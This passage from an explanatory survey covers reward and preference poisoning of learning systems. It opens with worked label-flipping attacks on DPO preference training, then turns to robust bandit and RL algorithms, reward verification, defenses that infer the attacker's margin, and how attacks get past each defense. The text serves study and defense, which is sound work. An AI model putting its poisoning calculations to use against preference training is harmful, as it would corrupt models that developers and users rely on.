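where $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. The change is the same whatever the current weights are, so the attacker can plan all the flips before training starts. If $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at the target weights $\theta^{\dagger}$, the attacker needs a set $F$ of flips with

$$\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^{\dagger}.$$

The gradient at the target is then zero, and the learner settles there.

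Suppose the only feature is length, which is 1 for the longer answer in each pair and 0 for the shorter. People preferred the longer answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the attacker wants a weight of −10, so that the model prefers short answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO's reference model has a weight of zero, and there is no other penalty on the weights, then $g^{\dagger}$ is about −5.3. Each flip adds 0.1, so the attacker needs 53 flips.

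If $\beta$ is actually 0.2, the same 53 flips produce a weight of about −5, half the attacker's target. Reaching −10 would take 68 flips. But the model prefers short answers with either weight, so an attacker who only wanted to reverse the preference would not have needed to know $\beta$.

To calculate an exact attack, the attacker has to know all the comparisons and their labels, the features, $\beta$, the reference model and the strength of any penalty on the weights. The paper does not analyze an attacker who has to estimate these, but its results suggest what would happen. Write $V$ for the table of all the $v_i$ and $x$ for a list with a 1 for each flipped label and a 0 for each of the others. The paper proves that the final weights are within $\|Vx+g^{\dagger}\|_2/m$ of the target, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With estimates $\hat V$ and $\hat g^{\dagger}$,

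$$\|Vx+g^{\dagger}\|_2\le\|\hat Vx+\hat g^{\dagger}\|_2+\|(V-\hat V)x\|_2+\|g^{\dagger}-\hat g^{\dagger}\|_2 .$$

The attacker can make the first term on the right small but cannot see the other two. The attack may therefore look perfect in the attacker's own calculations and still miss the target, and the attacker can no longer be sure that it has found the smallest number of flips.

The guarantees also do not carry over directly to the neural networks used in practice, where the effect of a flip on the gradient generally depends on the current parameters. Because the parameters change throughout training, the attacker would also have to predict the course of training to plan an exact attack.

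Full knowledge does not guarantee success either. The attacker can only flip existing labels, and there may be no combination of flips that reaches the chosen target. In an experiment with real preference data, the researchers avoided this problem by flipping 7 of 50 comparisons and using the resulting policy as the target. Both of their algorithms found the same seven flips. This shows that the search works when a solution exists, but not that attackers can reach targets of their own choosing.

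An attacker who can add new comparisons has more freedom, but the paper cites a result by Nika and colleagues that the number needed to mislead offline RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A precise change in behavior therefore probably needs more than the small, near-constant number of examples that can plant an association. An attacker can often plant a crude association without knowing the training process, as long as later training does not undo it. A precise change requires knowing the data and the training method in advance, because the attacker cannot watch the learner and correct mistakes along the way.

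## What follows for those who defend learning systems?

A company that keeps its learning algorithm secret gains little protection from attacks that work on any no-regret learner. Cryptographers have long advised against relying on secret algorithms. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. A key is random, and its owner can quickly replace it after a leak. A learning algorithm is easier to guess, because most systems use one of a few published methods, and harder to replace, because changing the method can mean rebuilding the system.

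Secrecy helps more against attacks tailored to one model. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested poisoned images on networks unfamiliar to the attacker, most attacks rarely succeeded. Preparing the images on several networks at once partly restored their success rate.

### What a defender can usefully hide

Most reward attacks depend on knowing which action each reward belongs to. If a news site encrypted the article labels in its click records, an intruder could still delete clicks but could not choose which articles lost them. Deleting half of all clicks at random would halve every article's click rate and leave the best article ranked first.

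Hiding the learner's choices doesn't work if the attacker is a member of the public. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a form of click fraud in which a bot keeps making searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it, so the ad seems unpopular. The platform has to show the bot the ad, so it cannot hide which ad it chose.

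Hiding settings such as the discount factor makes an attack cruder but doesn't prevent it. For the learner that earns 1 per step in state A and 2 in state B, a penalty just above 8 is enough to keep it in A if the discount factor is 0.9. An attacker who didn't know the factor could assume 0.99 to be safe, which would require a penalty above 98. The attack would still work, but each false reward would be about twelve times as large and so easier to notice.

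A defender can also prevent the attacker from exploring across a series of learners. U2's guarantee doesn't cover attacks on a company that trains only once, but such a company is still vulnerable to LCB-H and the mixed attack.

### Learning when some rewards may be false

A defender can instead assume that an attack is under way and use a learner that tolerates some tampering, but the defender does not know the attacker's budget $C$, the total amount of tampering. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this problem for bandits, where ordinary learners fail. One standard algorithm, for example, tries all arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below another's. It does this after only a few observations, so an attacker can get the best arm dropped by falsifying on the order of $\log T$ early rewards. The learner then cannot correct the mistake, because it never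 tries that arm again.

If the defender knows $C$, the remedy is a wider margin of error. Changes that add up to $C$ can shift the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so the learner uses

$$\text{margin}(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2AT/\delta)}{n(a)}}+\frac{C}{n(a)},$$

where $A$ is the number of arms, $n(a)$ the number of times it has pulled arm $a$, and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. It then drops arms later, and its regret has an extra term proportional to $C$. Some loss of this size is unavoidable. If one arm gives 1 and another gives 0, an attacker can make them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess, and loses $C/2$ on average.

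When the attack budget $C$ is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log T$ copies of the algorithm. In each round the learner picks copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. With a budget of 100, the seventh copy runs about once in 128 rounds and receives less than one unit of false reward on average, so it behaves almost as if there were no attack. The faster copies, which run more often, settle on an arm early, perhaps the wrong one. When a slower copy drops an arm, all the faster ones have to drop it too, which corrects their mistakes.

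The race's regret is the usual amount times a factor that grows with $C$. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves on this with an algorithm that also does not require knowing $C$. Its regret is the usual amount plus a term proportional to $C$.

The race depends on the learner's random choice staying secret until the attacker has acted. The attacker may know the whole algorithm and the probability of each arm, but must decide on its changes before the learner chooses. The learner makes a new choice in every round, and that choice is much closer to a cryptographic key than the algorithm is.

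### Why a low regret makes a learner cheap to mislead

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, study a stronger attacker, who sees the learner's choice before changing the reward. Actions have $d$ features, and the available actions can differ from round to round. Their learner gives less weight to rewards for actions whose features are still rare in its data, because a false reward would do the most damage there. If it knows $C$, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order

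$$d\sqrt T+dC,$$

leaving out logarithms, and no algorithm can do much better.

If the learner does not know $C$, it has to prepare for some budget $\bar C$. Its regret is then of order $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ as long as the attacker stays within that budget, and may grow in proportion to $T$ otherwise. With 10 features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Budget the learner prepares for | Bound on regret, with or without an attack | Average per round |
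|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1,010,000 | 1.01 |

A learner that prepared for no attack would have a bound of 10,000. Preparing for an attack budget of $\sqrt T$, here 1,000, only doubles the bound, and this is what He and colleagues recommend. Preparing for ten times that budget makes the bound much larger, even if no attack comes. If rewards differ by at most 1, the bound in the last row guarantees nothing.

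He and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most $R$, an attacker with a budget of order $R/d$ can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

A learner with lower regret on clean data can be easier to mislead. Suppose a sports article gets 0.5 clicks per showing on two news sites, while a travel article gets 0.4 on the first site and 0.6 on the second. If a learner's regret on the first site is at most 50 over 10,000 rounds, it shows the travel article at most 500 times on average. On the second site, an attacker deletes one in three clicks on the travel article, which makes the site look exactly like the first to the learner. On average, the learner again shows the travel article at most 500 times, so the attacker deletes at most 100 clicks and the learner loses at least 950. If the learner's regret on the first site were at most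 25, the attacker would need to delete at most 50 clicks on average. A learner that kept returning to the travel article would lose more clicks on clean data from the first site, but the attacker would have to delete more clicks to mislead it on the second.

### Two ways of counting the attacker's budget

Robust learners are compatible with the finding that attackers can steer any no-regret learner with little corruption, because the papers measure corruption differently. Lykouris et al. let the attacker prepare a change for every arm and count the largest one in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. He et al. count only the changes that reach the learner.

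On the news site with three articles, the attacker needed at most 250 units of actual change over 10,000 rounds to promote the worst article. The same attack prepares a change of 0.5 for the best article in every round, so its budget is 5,000 as Lykouris and colleagues count it. A regret guarantee that grows with this budget does not rule out the attack's success, because a learner that always showed the worst article would lose only 4,000.

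The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider attackers who change both rewards and transitions in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Without knowing $C$, their learner has a regret over $T$ episodes of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac1\Delta,\sqrt T\Big\}+C,$$

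where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. The formula leaves out logarithms and the size of the environment. The learner runs several base algorithms, each prepared for a different budget, and picks one at random in each episode. If one of them earns less than its guarantee allows compared with the others, it must have prepared for too little tampering.

The bound on regret grows with the size of the environment. For one suitable base algorithm, it is of order $\sqrt{SAT}+S^2A+SAC$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of episodes and $C$ the total amount of tampering. With 10 states and 4 actions, each unit of tampering adds about 40 to the bound. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, a tampering budget of 1,000 over a million episodes gives a bound of about 47,000, or 0.047 per episode. These figures ignore logarithms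 and a factor for the length of the episode.

Wei and colleagues measure the tampering in each episode by the largest change at any state and action, even one the learner never visits. The mixed attack applies its rule to non-target actions in every episode, so its total tampering grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee does not help against it. The guarantee is useful when an attacker tampers with only a few episodes, perhaps because the company soon discovers the break-in.

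More recent bounds are not always more useful. For environments with unknown transitions, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret of order

$$U+\sqrt{UC},\qquad U=\frac{H^2S^4A\log^2 T}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

plus a smaller term. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, $U$ is about 7.6 billion after a million episodes. If a step can cost the learner at most 1, it cannot lose more than 10 million in that time. The square root also looks better than a plain $C$, but this may come from a different definition of regret, as Wei and colleagues note for an earlier bound of similar form.

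Not knowing the attacker's budget $C$ can also make a guarantee impossible. In contextual pricing, a seller learns what to charge different customers. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that, without knowing $C$, no algorithm can keep its regret to order $C+\log T$ with probability at least $1-1/T$ for every budget. This holds even if the attacker chooses all the changes in advance, without watching the learner.

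Deep learners usually lack such guarantees, so researchers may try to train them to be robust instead. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new task from the experience in their input, without changing their parameters. An attacker can poison the rewards in that input after training has ended. The paper develops a training procedure meant to make the model discount these false rewards.

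### Checking rewards against known limits

The simplest check replaces any reward outside the range of honest rewards with the nearest value inside it. Wei and colleagues use it to handle unbounded tampering. It can completely defeat an attack that relies on extreme rewards, such as the large negative ones in the examples with states A and B. The defender needs to know the range of honest rewards but nothing about the attack.

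Some genuine rewards have no useful range, such as sales that include a few enormous orders. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) presents a learner for rewards with such extreme values. If the learner doesn't know how extreme they can be, the paper's bound is weaker than the best that theory might allow.

A range check also lets through the zeros that the mixed attack reports, and it does little to protect bandit learners. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the average rewards can report zero for every non-target arm. Against a learner with regret of order $\log T$, this attack requires changing the rewards by a total of order $\log T$.

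The limits make UCB slightly harder to attack. Without them, an attacker can succeed with a total change of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, but Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who stays within them needs order $\log T$. This is because UCB never stops pulling any arm. For large enough $t$, it has pulled every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, whatever the rewards. But that is only about 13 pulls in the first million rounds, so the attacker would need little extra effort.

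### Verifying a few rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner check the true reward in some rounds, through a secure channel or an audit. They prove that, over $T$ rounds, an average of order $\log T$ checks is enough to restore the usual regret, no matter how much the attacker tampers, and that fewer are not enough.

One method from Rangi and colleagues explores with verified rewards and then commits to the best arm. Suppose the news site used it on its three articles and wanted to keep the chance of a mistake below 5%. Using a standard margin of error, the site would need to check about 310 showings of each article, or 930 in 10,000 rounds. Over a billion rounds, it would need only about 1,700 checks in total. If two articles were almost equally popular, though, the checking phase might not end in time. Rangi and colleagues also offer a version of UCB that avoids this problem.

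This defense stops even an attacker who knows everything, and the defender doesn't have to know anything about the attack. However, the trusted channel has to confirm the action as well as the reward, because if the attacker has replaced the learner's action, the true reward is for an action the learner did not choose. The results also cover only bandits.

With a firm limit $B$ on the number of checks, the guarantee is weaker. If the attacker's budget is unlimited, the learner cannot fully recover unless $B$ grows in proportion to $T$. Against an attacker with budget $C$ who has to prepare the changes before seeing the learner's choice, the regret is at most of order

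$$\min\Big\{C,\frac{T}{\sqrt B}\Big\},$$

leaving out logarithms. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the bound stops growing at about 10,000, however much the attacker spends. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a limited number of checks can do as much against an attacker who sees the choice first.

### Using the attacker's thrift as evidence

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes a defense against a fully informed attacker who makes the smallest reward change that puts the target policy ahead by a margin $\varepsilon$. Because the change is the smallest possible, any alternative that the attacker had to make less attractive ends up exactly $\varepsilon$ behind the target, which gives the defender a clue.

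Suppose two articles truly average 0.9 and 0.5 clicks, and the attacker wants the second to lead by 0.1. The smallest change, measured as a distance, lowers the first average by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, so the site sees 0.65 and 0.75. If the site knows the margin is 0.1, it can infer that the true averages could be $0.65+\alpha$ and $0.75-\alpha$ for any $\alpha\ge 0$. Showing the second article more than half the time could do very badly if $\alpha$ is large. Showing each article half the time averages 0.7 clicks whatever $\alpha$ is, compared with 0.5 for a site that trusts the poisoned averages and shows only the second article.

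With several states, the defender solves

$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger},\,\psi\big\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every suspicious pair } (s,a).$$

Here $\hat R$ stands for the poisoned rewards, and $\psi$ gives the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. A pair is suspicious if switching to action $a$ in state $s$ puts the policy exactly $\varepsilon$ behind the target. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones.

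The defender usually has to guess an upper limit on the margin. If the guess is 0.1 and the attacker chooses 0.2, the articles appear to average 0.6 and 0.8. The defense then misses the attack and adopts the attacker's target. The attacker only has to increase each change from 0.25 to 0.3 to get past it. But a high guess can make a site suspect an attack when there is none. If the true averages were 0.65 and 0.75, this mistake would lose the site 0.05 clicks per showing.

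In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic let the defender learn this setting over $T$ rounds against an attacker who adapts. One of their methods falls behind the best fixed setting by only order $\sqrt T$. Learning this way takes many encounters with the attacker, so it is of little use to a company that trains once.

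### Recovering after an attack

Some defenses try to repair the damage after an attack succeeds. *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023) describes a three-stage method for learners whose training environment an attacker has altered. In the preparation stage, many learners pool what they have learned about how such environments behave. In the diagnosis stage, a learner uses this shared knowledge to work out how its current environment behaves. In the recovery stage, it corrects its policy by practicing on imagined experience. Xu reports that the method repairs poisoned policies efficiently in simulated tasks, including CartPole.

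The defender needs reliable shared knowledge and an untampered environment after training, but does not need to know what the attacker changed. An attacker who controls both training and deployment could also mislead the diagnosis.

The table compares the defenses by the information they need.

| Defense | Attacker it can stop | What the defender must know about the attack | What can get past it |
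|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption-robust learner with a chosen budget | Anyone who stays within the budget | A limit on the total tampering | A larger budget |
| Range check | One who needs extreme rewards | Nothing | The mixed attack; most attacks on bandits |
| Verified rewards | Any reward poisoner, in a bandit | Nothing | Replaced actions; a compromised channel |
| Policy designed for a supposed attack | An informed attacker who makes the smallest change | A limit on the attacker's margin | A larger margin |
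| Recovery after training | One who alters only the training environment | That deployment is clean | Tampering that continues in deployment |

### Choosing attackers for a test

A useless defense can easily seem to work if it is tested only against weak attacks. In the Hopper experiments of Xu, Zeng and Singh, changes at random times hardly hurt an undefended SAC learner, while the same number of well-aimed changes ruined its performance.

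This is a good reason to test against attackers who know both the defense and the learner. Banihashem and colleagues point out that a strategic attacker might choose the margin in response to the defender's guess. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* treats the search for the best manipulation as a decision problem, which gives testers a systematic way to find strong attacks. Proofs of robustness need the same scrutiny. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham write in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most such proofs assume an attacker who edits a dataset once, before training. But someone who gives feedback to a model that keeps learning can watch how the model responds and adapt the attack.

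The opposing view is that tests that assume all-knowing attackers exaggerate the everyday risk and lead companies to adopt protection they do not need. A click-fraud bot cannot read a platform's internal records or replace its actions. In the example with 10 features, preparing for an attack budget of 10,000 instead of 1,000 raises the regret bound from 20,000 to 110,000. If attacks that large are rare, the defense may harm users more than the attackers do.

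Testers should treat an attacker's knowledge and access differently. Algorithms leak, and attackers can often succeed without knowing them, so testers have little reason to withhold the algorithm from the simulated attacker. Access is harder to get, so the test should limit it to what a real attacker could plausibly have. In a test of a news site's defense against outsiders, the simulated attacker would know the ranking algorithm and the defense in full but could only send searches and clicks.

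Testers should also include uninformed attackers. The most harmful informed attack does at least as much damage as any uninformed one, but the informed attack that changes the rewards least may be easier to recognize. Banihashem and colleagues found that their defense worked less well when they added random noise to the poisoned rewards, because the alternatives were no longer exactly $\varepsilon$ behind the target and the defense overlooked some of them. An attacker who has to estimate the environment would unintentionally disturb these gaps in much the same way.
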